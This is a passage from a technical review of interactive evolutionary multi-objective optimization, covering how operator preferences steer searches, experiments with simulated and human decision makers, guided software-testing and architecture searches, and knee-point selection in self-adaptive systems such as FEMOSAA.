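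In tests on standard problems, Quadt and colleagues' method was better at finding the most preferred solution than a less readable alternative and an earlier tree-based method, but its final populations were slightly worse on average. It also chooses the next pair to ask about by balancing how good the candidates seem against how uncertain those estimates are. Most of the interactive algorithms they review choose pairs at random, show a varied sample, or keep asking about the current favorite.

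When the search consults the operator also matters. Li, Lai and Yao (2022), in *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank*, run the search without the operator at first, because people can't judge poor early candidates sensibly, and then ask at fixed intervals. The review describes a 2014 method that starts from the number of consultations the operator is willing to give. It divides the distance between the starting population and the best conceivable point into equal parts and asks for a choice after each one, so an operator who offers five consultations won't use them all before the search has made progress.

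### Constraints

A search with a constraint needs a rule for ranking candidates that break it. One common rule, described in the review, ranks every acceptable candidate ahead of every unacceptable one. It ranks acceptable candidates by their objectives as usual, and unacceptable ones by how far they exceed the limits. Under a limit of 200 ms, D ranks ahead of C, even though C was on the original front and D was not. This rule is stricter than the penalties described earlier, under which a very low cost could offset a slight breach of the limit.

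Strictness has a drawback when the operator changes a limit during the run. If they tighten it to 90 ms, all four original configurations become unacceptable. The search then ranks them A, B, D, C by excess delay and ignores cost until it finds something faster than 90 ms. Tightening the limit in smaller steps would keep some acceptable candidates in the population for longer, and the search would continue to compare them on cost.

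With two or more limits, the program again needs an exchange rate, this time to compare configurations that break different limits. Suppose delay must stay under 200 ms and cost under $35. Configuration A is $5 over the cost limit, and configuration C is 20 ms over the delay limit. If the program adds up the raw excesses, A scores 5 and C scores 20, so A looks better. If it first divides each excess by its scale, $20 for cost and 100 ms for delay, A scores 0.25 and C scores 0.20, so C looks better. The operator stated only two firm limits, but which configuration survives depends on how the program weighs dollars against milliseconds.

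### A full cycle of one algorithm

iTDEA, an interactive algorithm that asks the operator only to pick a favorite, shows how these parts work together. It builds on a method by Karahan (2008), in *Preference-Based Flexible Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, which keeps candidates spread out by giving each a territory. A new candidate that falls inside its nearest neighbor's territory does not join the front that the search is keeping. In *An interactive territory defining evolutionary algorithm* (Koksalan and Karahan, 2010), the operator's choices determine where the territories are small and where they are large.

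Suppose the search has run for a while and holds A, B and C. Each territory extends 0.2 in every direction on the scales used above, or 20 ms in delay and $4 in cost. The search then produces a configuration at 160 ms and $24. None of the three dominates it, but the search discards it because it differs from B by only 10 ms and $1. At this stage the operator needs a rough view of the whole front, and near-copies of B would clutter the screen.

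The program now shows the three configurations, and the operator picks B. To turn this into a direction, the program calculates B's favorable weights, the weights that present B in the best light. They are inversely proportional to the distances between B and the ideal point, which combines the best value found on each objective:

*λₖ* = [1/(*fₖ* − *fₖ**)] / Σⱼ [1/(*fⱼ* − *fⱼ**)].

The ideal point here is 100 ms and $15. B is 0.5 away from it on both objectives, so each weight is 0.5. The program then marks a preferred region around these weights, such as delay weights between 0.35 and 0.65, and shrinks the territories inside it to 0.05.

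If the resumed search produces the configuration at 160 ms and $24 again, it is accepted, because its delay weight of about 0.43 is inside the preferred region, where territories are smaller. A configuration at 140 ms and $27, with a delay weight of 0.6, is also accepted. Territories stay large elsewhere, so A and C remain as rough alternatives, but the search spends little effort around them.

At the next consultation, the operator sees several configurations close to B. If they pick the one at 140 ms and $27, the program centers a smaller region on a delay weight of 0.6, shrinks the territories again and continues. After a few rounds, the candidates cluster around the operator's choice. The operator never sees the weights. Because the weights apply to the largest distance rather than to a sum, the method could converge on F just as easily.

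But the first choice strongly affects the search. If the operator picks B only because it looks like a safe middle option, the search concentrates around it, and later screens show mostly variations on B.

### How reliable the operator's statements are

Every form of input relies on the operator having a preference and reporting it accurately. *MCDM, EMO and Hybrid Approaches* lists several ways this can fail, including mistakes, contradictory answers, pairs the operator can't compare, and anchoring, the tendency to judge later options by the first ones seen. An operator whose first screen shows only A and D, at $40 and $30, may decide $30 is cheap and stop before the search finds B at $25. The review treats these problems as open and gives no measure of how common they are.

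An operator's answers sometimes contradict each other. If they prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B, no value function can fit all three answers. The program has to choose which answer to give less weight, but it can't distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. The latest answer is the best guide if the operator has changed their mind, but the worst if they made a mistake.

Operators often change their minds because they learn from what they see. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues describe an algorithm that gives older answers less weight and keeps the population varied. They also describe a method that archives earlier candidates. When the operator turns to a different part of the front, the search brings back archived candidates from that area instead of starting again from a population evolved for other preferences.

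Operators also tend to stop early. Afsar and colleagues report that people using interactive methods on real problems go through surprisingly few rounds. One explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and every move along a front involves a loss. Going from B to A saves 50 ms, but the operator may feel the extra $15 more strongly and stay put. The NAUTILUS family of methods avoids this by starting from a poor design and improving every objective at once until it reaches the front. For the web service, it might start at 220 ms and $40 and offer the operator steps such as 190 ms and $33 or 170 ms and $36.

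The most serious gap is an objective that the operator cares about but never gave to the search. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues call such an objective hidden. Suppose design D rarely fails and design B fails often, but the search compares them only on delay and cost, so it ranks B higher. If the program shows both, the operator will choose D, and this apparently irrational choice is a clue that an objective is missing.

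Their method compares the operator's rankings with every quantity the system records, including those the search isn't optimizing, and adds as objectives the ones that best explain the rankings. It also drops objectives that don't seem to matter, which saves computation. An earlier version sometimes dropped an objective that did matter because, once all the candidates were equally good on it, it no longer explained the operator's choices. The new version guards against this.

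The method could detect the problem with configuration E, which answers every request with an error page, only if the system recorded failed requests and the operator saw them and ranked E low for that reason. Otherwise, the operator's rankings would not show that anything was missing.

### Tests with simulated operators

Experiments with people are slow, and the experimenter usually can't tell whether the final design was the one the participant would have liked best. López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2015), in *Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO*, proposed replacing the person with a program that has a known value function. If that function equates $1 an hour with 5 ms, design B scores highest, and a search that ends at C falls short by the equivalent of 20 ms. The experimenter can repeat the test hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They also used earlier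 models of bias and inconsistency to make the program's judgments imperfect, then tested one interactive algorithm with it.

More realistic preferences were harder to satisfy. In *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms*, Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021) gave their simulated operator an S-shaped value function based on models from behavioral economics, in which an improvement matters a lot around some middle level and little at either extreme. Such an operator might hardly notice the difference between 60 and 80 ms, care a great deal about the difference between 140 and 160, and consider 400 and 420 equally bad. On standard problems with two and three objectives, neither of two leading algorithms consistently found the simulated operator's favorite solution. Problems with so few objectives are relatively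 easy, so the result casts doubt on earlier successes with simpler functions.

Yadav and Deb (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, used neural networks in place of a human operator. One network takes a design and classifies its objectives into those that should improve, those that are satisfactory and those that may get worse. Another generates the limits, with some randomness to imitate human imprecision. They trained both on designs labeled by their position relative to a target hidden from the methods under test.

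Yadav and Deb compared four methods on eight problems with two to eight objectives, from four starting points each, and allowed up to 11 consultations per run. In STEM, from 1971, the operator specifies which satisfactory objectives may get worse and by how much. STOM and GUESS use reference points, and NIMBUS sorts the objectives into classes. A run succeeded if every objective ended up satisfactory or better than it needed to be. The table adds up the individual runs they report.

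| Method | Successes with two or three objectives (16 runs) | Successes with four to eight objectives (16 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GUESS | 16 | 10 |
| STOM | 15 | 1 |
| NIMBUS | 11 | 1 |
| STEM | 10 | 2 |

GUESS clearly did best, and Yadav and Deb note that earlier studies with people had also favored it. With four or more objectives, the other three methods succeeded in only 4 of 48 runs.

Some of these failures are probably due more to the simulated operator than to the methods. A run ended when two rounds in a row produced the same design. Yadav and Deb explain that the limits set by their networks sometimes kept STEM and NIMBUS from reaching a new design, which ended the run too soon. A person who saw the same design twice might well loosen a limit and continue. Each problem also had only one target, so the 16 runs in each column cover just four sets of preferences.

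A simulated operator can show whether a search copes with a particular preference or kind of error, and how much that error worsens the results. It can't show how often real operators make the error, because the experimenter decides that in advance. It also won't get tired, or realize halfway through that it forgot about reliability, unless someone programs it to. Afsar and colleagues add that a value function alone can't be used to test methods based on reference points, because it provides no obvious way to choose one. Researchers have to add rules for choosing reference points, and those rules may not resemble what people do.

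### Experiments with people

*An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties* (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison with human participants among these sources. The same researchers had found no statistically significant differences in a smaller experiment, published in 2023, in which each participant used both NIMBUS and the reference point method. In the 2024 study, 164 students at the University of Málaga each used one of three methods on the same problem, which had three objectives. Of these, 64 used E-NAUTILUS, a member of the NAUTILUS family, 56 used the reference point method and 44 used NIMBUS. The students then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last column gives the probability of differences at least this large if the methods were equal.

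| Statement | E-NAUTILUS | Reference points | NIMBUS | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first results reflected my preferences | 4.97 | 4.05 | 5.34 | 0.0004 |
| I felt in control | 4.84 | 4.94 | 4.73 | 0.98 |
| I felt tired | 2.95 | 4.25 | 4.34 | 0.0001 |
| I think I found the best solution | 4.33 | 4.28 | 5.05 | 0.038 |
| I am satisfied with the solution I chose | 5.14 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 0.007 |

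Users of E-NAUTILUS were the least tired, although they took the longest, averaging 966 seconds against 844 for NIMBUS and 813 for reference points. All of them reached the fourth round, while about 45 percent of NIMBUS users and 36 percent of reference point users stopped earlier. This fits the idea that people find it easier to continue when nothing gets worse, but E-NAUTILUS also starts far from the front, so its users needed several rounds to reach a useful solution.

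NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their final choice. Reference point users gave the lowest ratings for how well the first results matched their request, possibly because a reference point lets people ask for something impossible. NIMBUS requires users to state which objectives may get worse, so the results surprise them less. Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues suggest using a method like E-NAUTILUS to explore the front and one like NIMBUS to choose a final design.

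The findings on tiredness are firmer than those on satisfaction. The study made 30 such comparisons, and 13 had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. Only four remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.0017: tiredness, the feeling that the process took too many rounds, how easily users could return to earlier solutions, and how well the first results reflected their preferences. The differences in satisfaction and in confidence about having found the best solution are not significant after the correction.

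These results also seem to conflict with the simulated ones, in which a method based on reference points easily beat NIMBUS. However, GUESS is a different method from the one the students used, and the two studies measured different things. Yadav and Deb knew the target and could check whether each run reached it. The Málaga experiment had no known target, so a satisfied student may still have missed a design they would have liked better. It also had no group that only chose from a finished front, and everyone received the three objectives in advance, so it could not test whether taking part in the search helps people notice a missing objective.

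## Guided searches over software designs: two experiments

Unlike the Málaga study, two experiments in software engineering ran the same search with and without a person and gave both versions the same number of evaluations. One let software testers change the weights of six objectives, and the other added software engineers' opinions to the score.

Studies of this kind with real people are usually small. *iSBSE Review Data Extraction*, a set of records on interactive searches in software engineering, describes 22 studies from 2009 to 2016. Fifteen had human participants, and only two of those had more than 20. Five others simulated the user, and two only proposed or demonstrated a tool.

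### Sliders for software testers

Marculescu, Poulding and colleagues (2015) ran one of the two larger studies, reported in *Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing*. Their tool searches for test cases, which are inputs a tester gives a program to see how it behaves. In an earlier trial at a company, the tool had produced useful tests that the engineers said they would not have considered, but only five engineers took part.

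The program under test in the larger study sorts points on a plane into clusters using k-means, a standard method. Each test case gives it the points and the number of clusters to look for. The tool runs the program on each case and measures six things: the number of clusters, the number of rounds the program needs to settle, the average and range of cluster sizes, and the average and range of the "silhouette," which shows how clearly a point belongs to its own cluster. The search tries to raise both silhouette measures and the range of sizes, and to lower the other three. Marculescu and colleagues chose these directions arbitrarily.

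Each objective has a slider on a browser dashboard. A candidate's score is

score = Σ *wᵢvᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the slider setting for objective *i* and *vᵢ* is the candidate's result, rescaled using the best and worst results the search has seen so far. The rescaling removes the effect of different units. As a weighted sum, the score can still miss designs that lie in a dent in the front, as it missed configuration F.

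After a set number of steps, the search pauses and the dashboard plots the current candidates. The tester can look at any candidate in detail, save it, move the sliders and resume the search. The tool can't determine whether the program behaved correctly, so the tester has to recognize behavior worth checking.

The participants were 58 master's students at the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden, near the end of a course on software testing. Most had no industrial experience and had never worked with clustering. Each student spent 45 minutes using the sliders and 45 minutes making test cases by hand, in random order, aiming to cover a wide range of interesting behavior. In the manual session, students dragged points around the plane, chose the number of clusters and saw the same six measurements.

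The students saved 4,154 test cases from the guided search and 461 they made by hand. Marculescu and colleagues then sorted all of them into six groups, each containing test cases that behaved similarly.

| Group | Cases from guided search | Cases made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,392 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 293 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 75 |
| 6 | 0 | 58 |

Groups 1 and 2 contain 46 percent of the guided cases and no manual ones, so the guided search reached behavior that the students had not reached by hand. Conversely, groups 5 and 6 contain 29 percent of the manual cases and no guided ones. The number of groups was arbitrary, and fewer groups would probably have shown more overlap.

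The manual cases were also more spread out. With the sliders, students could make an objective less important or switch it off, but they couldn't reverse its direction. A tester who suspected that the program failed when it needed many rounds to settle could not direct the search toward such cases, because it always favored fewer rounds. The tester could try to build one by hand. Marculescu and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods. They did not count the faults that either set of tests would reveal, so variety of behavior is itself a proxy for finding faults.

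To find out what the sliders contributed, the researchers reran each student's search with the same number of steps but with all six weights equal and fixed. They compared the results using an effect size that estimates the chance that a random case from one set has a higher value than a random case from the other. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and values near 0 or 1 mean a very large difference.

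| Objective | Guided vs. manual | Guided vs. unguided, saved cases only | Guided vs. unguided, whole final population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 0.432 | 0.454 | 0.423 |
| Rounds to settle | 0.715 | 0.779 | 0.923 |
| Average silhouette | 0.673 | 0.377 | 0.392 |
| Silhouette range | 0.217 | 0.185 | 0.983 |
| Average cluster size | 0.722 | 0.978 | 0.184 |
| Range of cluster sizes | 0.603 | 0.918 | 0.754 |

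The sliders clearly changed the outcome, but Marculescu and colleagues report that the guided search generally ended further from the best values of the fixed objectives than the unguided one. Some individual figures look unreliable. Silhouette range and average cluster size go from one extreme to the other between the last two columns, and the paper gives a p-value of 0.60 for the effect size of 0.184, though a difference that large would be highly significant even with only one case per student.

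Marculescu and colleagues explain the worse scores by noting that a search does better when its weights stay constant, although testers rarely know the right weights in advance. The students also had a different goal, since they were asked for a wide range of interesting behavior rather than the best total on six objectives with arbitrary directions.

The control run does not show whether the students' guidance produced groups 1 and 2. The grouping included only guided and manual cases, so the unguided search may have reached the same behavior. If it did, automation was enough to find what the manual testers missed, even without the sliders.

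Using the sliders also took more effort. After each session, the students filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The table shows the difference in average ratings between the two methods.

| Rating | After first session | After second session |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.60 | 1.03 |
| Effort | 3.12 | 2.33 |
| Time pressure | 2.40 | 1.93 |
| Frustration | 0.38 | 2.31 |
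| Performance | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Students rated the guided search as significantly more mentally demanding after the first session, and as taking significantly more effort after both. Their ratings of frustration and performance did not differ significantly. The performance rating measured how well students thought they had done, so this result does not show that the two sets of tests were equally good.

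### Adding engineers' opinions to the score

Sliders only let the operator change the importance of predefined objectives. *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures*, which Ramírez, Romero and Ventura first published in Information Sciences in 2018, describes a search that also accepts opinions about the designs themselves. The search takes the classes of an existing program, which are its basic units of code, and groups them into components that provide services to one another. Each candidate is one such grouping.

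Three metrics measure the quality of a grouping, and lower values are better for all of them. *Coupling* is worse when related classes are in different components, or when one component contains most of the program. *External links* counts relationships between components that don't go through a well-defined interface. *Unconnected groups* compares the number of separate groups of connected classes with the number of components, since a component should ideally contain only one such group.

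The fitness function combines these metrics with the engineer's opinions:

fitness(*s*) = 0.5 *f*_obj(*s*) + 0.5 *f*_sub(*s*),

where *s* is a candidate and lower values are better. The engineer can change the two weights, but the experiment kept them equal. The objective part compares the candidate with every other candidate *z* on each metric *k*:

*f*_obj(*s*) = ½ (1 + max over *z* of [ min over *k* of (*fₖ*(*s*) − *fₖ*(*z*)) ]).

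The inner minimum finds the metric on which *s* does best against each rival, and the outer maximum finds the rival against which this best result is weakest. A value above 0.5 means that some rival is better on every metric. For the web service, dividing delay by 250 ms and cost by $50 gives 0.40 for A, 0.44 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.55 for D. D is above 0.5 because B dominates it. B scores slightly worse than A and C because D is close to it. This penalty for closeness discourages the search from crowding candidates together.

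The subjective part measures how well the candidate satisfies the engineer's preferences:

*f*_sub(*s*) = 1 − (1/*P*) Σ *wₚ* pref*ₚ*(*s*).

*P* is the number of preferences stated so far, *wₚ* reflects the engineer's confidence in each one, and pref*ₚ* is the degree to which the candidate satisfies it, from 0 to 1. If the engineer praises a component with 10 classes, and another candidate has a component with 8 of those classes and 2 others, the two components share 8 of their 12 distinct classes, so the candidate scores 0.67 on that preference. If the engineer asks for four components and the allowed range is two to six, a candidate with two components scores 0, one with three scores 0.5, and one with four scores 1.

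The published formula for a rejected component seems to have the wrong effect. It scores a candidate on the difference between the rejected component and whichever of the candidate's components is least like it. A candidate that keeps the rejected component intact gets the maximum score, because its other components share no classes with the rejected one, while a candidate that spreads those classes across all of its components scores lower. This may be a misprint, but if the program used the same formula, rejecting a component could have helped to preserve it.

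Nine people took part: four software engineers, two academics, two master's students and an undergraduate. They worked on Datapro4j, a data-processing library with 59 classes. The search paused three times and showed three candidates each time, so each person judged nine candidates in a run of 24,000 evaluations.

Participants mostly judged the designs rather than the metrics. In 81 judgments, they praised a component 24 times, rejected one 19 times, asked for a particular number of components 14 times, praised an interface twice and expressed no preference 18 times. They mentioned the metrics only four times, and in two of those judgments they set target values for all three metrics, which is equivalent to giving a reference point. Participants could also freeze components they liked so that the search would not change them, and they rated this among the most useful features.

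The table compares their nine runs with 30 unguided runs. The three metrics are averages over the final population.

| Measure | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.639 | 0.637 |
| Coupling (lower is better) | 0.640 | 0.366 |
| External links (lower is better) | 0.030 | 0.168 |
| Unconnected groups (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.165 |

The difference in hypervolume is negligible, since the unguided runs had a standard deviation of 0.017. The populations were very different, however. The guided search improved external links and unconnected groups less but achieved much better coupling. Part of the difference in coupling was there from the start, at 0.548 for guided runs and 0.619 for unguided ones, which is surprising because both starting populations should have been random. Among the designs that the search returned to the user, average coupling was much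 closer, at 0.414 with guidance and 0.419 without it.

The unguided search drifted toward designs with two or three large components. Merging two components makes all the links between them internal, which reduces the external links metric. Ramírez, Romero and Ventura explain that large components can also improve the unconnected groups metric. The drift was probably especially strong for Datapro4j because 49 of its 61 relationships were inheritance links, which the external links metric penalizes five times as heavily as simple associations.

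Many participants asked for four components, a requirement missing from the metrics, and the guided search quickly discarded designs of other sizes. This was to be expected once the score rewarded having four components. The result shows that the steering worked, but not that the designs were better. An unguided search restricted to four components from the start might have done just as well, and the program already had a setting for this.

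The original Datapro4j design provides a more independent test. It had four components, and the researchers checked how often the search recovered any of them.

| Result | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Designs containing an exact original component | 18 of 251 (7%) | 6 of 104 (6%) |
| Runs that produced at least one such design | 8 of 30 (27%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Designs with a component within two classes of an original | 73% | 77% |

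Guided runs were more likely to recover an original component at least once, but there were only nine guided runs, so the difference could be due to chance. About a third of the participants had worked with Datapro4j before and may have remembered its structure. The original designers may not have found the best structure, so resemblance to their design is only a rough measure of quality.

The participants liked the system. On a scale of one to eight, they gave an average of 6.13 to the statement that it could provide interesting solutions and 6.38 to the statement that it helped them discover new alternatives. Nobody rated the designs from the unguided search, so these ratings have no baseline.

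### How the choice of score decides the result

Guidance changes the goal of a search, so the result depends heavily on whose goal the experimenter uses to score it. A guided search uses part of its computation to pursue what the person wants, which leaves less for the original objectives than an unguided search would have. Guidance will therefore tend to look useless or harmful when scored by the original objectives, unless the person also helps the search around dead ends, as people did in the maze experiment.

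Suppose an unguided search for the web service returns A, B and C, with a hypervolume of 3,300. An operator who won't accept a delay above 160 ms then guides a second search, which returns one configuration at 120 ms and $30 and another at 140 ms and $24. The hypervolume falls to 3,260 because the second search returns no cheap, slow configurations. But this operator is better off, because the configuration at 140 ms is faster and cheaper than B.

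Asking users how satisfied they are has the opposite bias. They are judging a search that did what they asked, and they usually haven't seen what it would have found without them. They may also be pleased with a design because they helped make it, or because the screen doesn't show its faults, such as configuration E's error pages. Both kinds of evidence are common. Of the 15 studies with participants in *iSBSE Review Data Extraction*, 12 used numerical measures and nine used questionnaires.

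Cortellessa, Diaz-Pace and colleagues (2023) give a newer example of the problem in *Introducing Interactions in Multi-Objective Optimization of Software Architectures*. Their search changes a system's architecture to improve performance and reliability while limiting the effort the changes require and the number of known design mistakes. Halfway through, it sorts the candidates into four groups and shows the designer a typical design from each. The designer picks one, and the search restarts from there.

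In the measured runs, two of the researchers picked two designs for each of two test systems, a train booking service and a store's sales system. The table compares the results with an unguided search of the same total length. Its last two columns count the designs on one front that a single design on the other front matched or beat on all four objectives.

| System and chosen design | Guided hypervolume as share of unguided | Guided designs matched or beaten by unguided search | Unguided designs matched or beaten by guided search |
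|---|---|---|---|
| Booking, no known design mistakes | 57% | 0 of 2 | 3 of 14 |
| Booking, high reliability | 50% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 14 |
| Sales, fast | 74% | 12 of 13 | 0 of 89 |
| Sales, slow | 69% | 22 of 30 | 1 of 89 |

Guided searches scored poorly on hypervolume every time, and worst on the booking system, but the last two columns show a different pattern. In the first row, guidance found designs that matched or beat three of the unguided ones, and no unguided design matched or beat either guided one. The third row has the highest relative hypervolume, yet for almost every guided design there, the unguided search found one at least as good.

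Like dominance, these two columns don't depend on how much anyone values each objective, so a change in priorities can't explain most of the guided search's poor results on the sales system. Guidance could still have helped by improving some quality that nobody measured, or by giving the designer a shorter list to choose from.

The study also involved 14 real participants, mostly doctoral students, who explored 41,821 designs that the researchers had computed in advance and then answered a questionnaire. Steering a live search would have been impractical in a 45-minute session, since one step took about four hours. Participants were generally satisfied with the designs and the process, but had mixed opinions on how the process compared with full automation. Cortellessa and colleagues published the journal version in 2025.

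### ArchEvolve and its simulated architects

Real architecture decisions often involve several people who disagree. Mesioye, Falade and Akinola, in *ArchEvolve* (2025), address this by giving each architect a separate set of weights. A design's fitness is its value to the least satisfied architect:

fitness(*A*) = min( *U*(*A*, *w₁*), …, *U*(*A*, *w_N*) ),

where *U* is the weighted sum of the design's quality scores and *wᵢ* contains architect *i*'s weights. If three architects value one design at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 and another at 0.6 each, the first has the higher average, but the second wins. A neural network learns to predict the architects' ratings, and the system asks for new ones when the network is uncertain, as well as every ten generations.

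The experiment simulated three architects with fixed, conflicting weights. The online shop and the healthcare system were also simulated, although the abstract describes them as "two industrial case studies." With the neural network, ArchEvolve needed an average of 112 ratings for the shop and 135 for the healthcare system. Without it, the search reached its limits of 200 and 260 ratings. The reduction may be smaller with people, whose preferences are less consistent than fixed weights. Mesioye and colleagues acknowledge that only a study with human architects can test this.

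ArchEvolve also achieved a higher hypervolume than another guided search that used the average of the architects' weights (0.89 against 0.76 for the shop, and 0.82 against 0.69 for the healthcare system). The experiment had no unguided search, so it can't show whether guidance helped.

The results for agreement among the architects can't be correct as described. The paper measures consensus as the average distance between the final designs and each architect's ideal, so lower values mean more agreement. Each ideal scores 1 on that architect's top priorities and 0 on everything else. For the shop, each of the three architects has a different top priority, so no design can be close to all three ideals. The lowest possible average is about 0.82, but the paper reports 0.15. For the healthcare system, where each architect has two top priorities, the lowest possible average is about 1.15, but the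 paper reports 0.21.

The measure would be a poor guide even if the figures were right. A shop design perfect on all five qualities would score 2, because it would exceed each architect's "ideal" on four of them. A design with zero on all five would score 1, which counts as better agreement.

Some of the newer work uses real people instead of simulated users. Liang and colleagues had 12 people intervene in live runs of program evolution and then rate the experience and their workload.

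### Fairer tests

A fair comparison must judge success by something other than the search's original score or the user's satisfaction. One option is to hide part of the true objective from the search. Participants could receive a written brief for a web service with low delay, low cost and few failed requests, while the search optimizes only delay and cost. One group would guide the search, and another would spend the same amount of time choosing from the front of an unguided search. The experimenter would then score each group's final choice against the full brief.

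Under this test, configuration E would count as a failure, and guidance could improve the result by supplying the missing objective. But a written brief tells participants what to want, so the test can't show whether guiding a search helps people discover their preferences.

Participants could keep their own goals if outside judges rated the designs blind. For Datapro4j, experienced developers could compare guided and unguided designs without knowing which were which. Bush and Sayama came close to this by having every student rate all the designs in their experiment, but the students had also made those designs. Outside judges would still need to see more than a chart of scores. To judge the web service, they would have to send it requests.

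The unguided control should also include any simple facts that participants supply to the guided search. If participants keep asking for four components, the experimenter should run an unguided search limited to four, so that any remaining advantage must come from something else. For the testing tool, the experimenter could replay one student's slider movements in a search that starts from a different random population. If the replayed movements worked just as well, the students would have gained little by responding to what they saw.

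## Systems that adapt while in service

One step of the architecture search by Cortellessa and colleagues took about four hours, which is acceptable while engineers are still designing a system. A self-adaptive system, which changes its own configuration while in service, may have only minutes or seconds to find a new one.

Most such systems follow a loop called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyze, plan, execute and knowledge. For the web service, the monitor step measures delay, cost and traffic. The analyze step checks whether a change is needed, the plan step selects a new configuration, and the execute step applies it. All four steps use shared knowledge, such as the current goals and a model of the service.

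Evolutionary search can do the planning. *Search-Based Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 74 studies from 2009 to 2019 and found that researchers used search algorithms mostly for planning. Trying hundreds of configurations on live users would be slow and harmful. The evaluator can instead use a model to predict each candidate's delay and cost, so that only the final choice goes into service. A simpler alternative is a set of written rules, such as "add a server if delay exceeds 200 ms." Rules act almost instantly, but somebody has to foresee every condition and work out the right response.

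### FEMOSAA, an evolutionary planner

*FEMOSAA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner of this kind. Engineers first give it a feature model, a tree that lists everything that can change in the system and how those things depend on each other. The main test system was RUBiS, an auction site modeled on eBay, which ran on ordinary web server, database and cache software. Its feature model had 1,151 features, because each possible value of a setting counts as a feature.

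The usual encoding gives every feature an on/off gene. That makes 2¹¹⁵¹ combinations, including meaningless ones with two processor limits at once. FEMOSAA uses one gene for each real choice, such as the processor limit or the cache mode, which leaves 10 genes and about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

Many of these are still invalid. For example, the cache can't hold compressed data while transmission compression is on. FEMOSAA's mutation therefore picks a new value only from those that the other genes allow. It then checks every gene that depends on the changed one, mutates any that have become invalid, and repeats until all are valid. Switching on transmission compression might force the cache from compressed to off, which would then force the cache's memory and disk space to zero. Crossover works similarly. If swapping one gene between two parents would break a dependency, FEMOSAA swaps the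 related genes too. In the auction site tests, all the candidates in its final populations were valid, compared with fewer than 20 percent when the search used ordinary mutation and crossover.

The researchers tested the site with traffic patterned on visits to the 1998 soccer World Cup website. Every two minutes, for 102 rounds, FEMOSAA evolved 100 candidates for 10 generations to reduce response time and energy use, then put one into service. A second test used a synthetic system assembled from smaller services, with throughput and cost as the objectives. The table shows the average planning time, with FEMOSAA running on NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm.

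| Planner | Auction site | Synthetic system |
|---|---|---|
| FEMOSAA | 0.90 s | 0.08 s |
| Evolutionary search with a gene for every feature | 10.65 s | 0.24 s |
| Evolutionary search on an equally weighted sum | 0.99 s | 0.02 s |
| Exact search | 37.98 s | 54.54 s |

The exact search would find the best configuration if it had enough time, but it often hit its time limit. On the auction site, FEMOSAA did significantly better than each of three earlier planners on at least one objective. The statistical tests treat the 102 rounds as independent trials, but neighboring rounds had similar traffic, so the tests may overstate the certainty of the results.

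### Choosing a knee when nobody has set weights

The search returns a front of solutions, and one has to be chosen every two minutes. Chen and colleagues assume that no person is available to choose and that nobody knows the right weights for the objectives. FEMOSAA therefore picks the knee, the point on the front where a small improvement in either objective would make the other much worse.

To find it, the program draws a line between the two ends of the front and picks the candidate furthest from the line on the better side. For objectives *f* and *g*, both to be lowered, the distance is

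*d* = −(*af* + *bg* + *c*) / √(*a*² + *b*²),

where *a*, *b* and *c* describe the line. In the web service example, the ends are A (100 ms, $40) and C (220 ms, $15), and the knee is B (150 ms, $25).

With two objectives, choosing the candidate furthest from the line between A and C amounts to minimizing a weighted sum whose exchange rate comes from the ends of the front, not from the operator. Going from A to C adds 120 ms and saves $25, or 4.8 ms per dollar, so the chosen candidate is always the one with the lowest delay + 4.8 × cost. B scores 270, while A and C both score 292.

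A configuration that no operator would use can therefore change the choice. Suppose the search also finds one at 400 ms and $10. It becomes the new end of the front and changes the rate to 10 ms per dollar. C now has the lower score, 370 against 400 for B, so the service becomes 70 ms slower.

The method also fails when the front has a dent. If the search had found F (150 ms, $31) instead of B, F and D would both lie on the wrong side of the line, and A and C would tie at a distance of zero. FEMOSAA breaks ties at random, so it would pick either the most expensive configuration or the slowest one instead of a balanced one.

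In five of six settings on the auction site, choosing the knee was significantly better on at least one objective than choosing at random from the front. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, and the experiments did not test whether operators would have chosen the knee. Knee selection also needed good candidates. On the auction site, neither knee selection nor the dependency rules alone made a significant difference compared with a version that had neither.

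Setting weights in advance has its own problems. In the 2020 survey, 28 studies left the weights for engineers to supply, and 16 used equal weights. The survey's experiments show that equal weights can still strongly favor one objective, depending on the shape of the Pareto front.

### Adding a goal to a running system

Suppose the operator of the web service adds energy use as a third objective. B draws 300 watts and D draws 200, so B no longer dominates D, but the search may have already discarded D. The system also can't use the old scores to rank the current population, because they leave out energy. If it has been recording energy use, it can rescore its candidates at once. Otherwise it has to measure their energy use or learn to predict it. FEMOSAA's models for the auction site needed 120 intervals of data before the test began, which would take four hours at two minutes each.

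The operator also can't use progress charts to compare the search before and after the change, because hypervolume was an area in milliseconds times dollars and is now a volume that includes watts.

A new constraint is easier to add if the system already measures the relevant quantity, because it can check old measurements against the new limit. For example, a system that doesn't count failed requests can't enforce a limit on them until someone adds that measurement.

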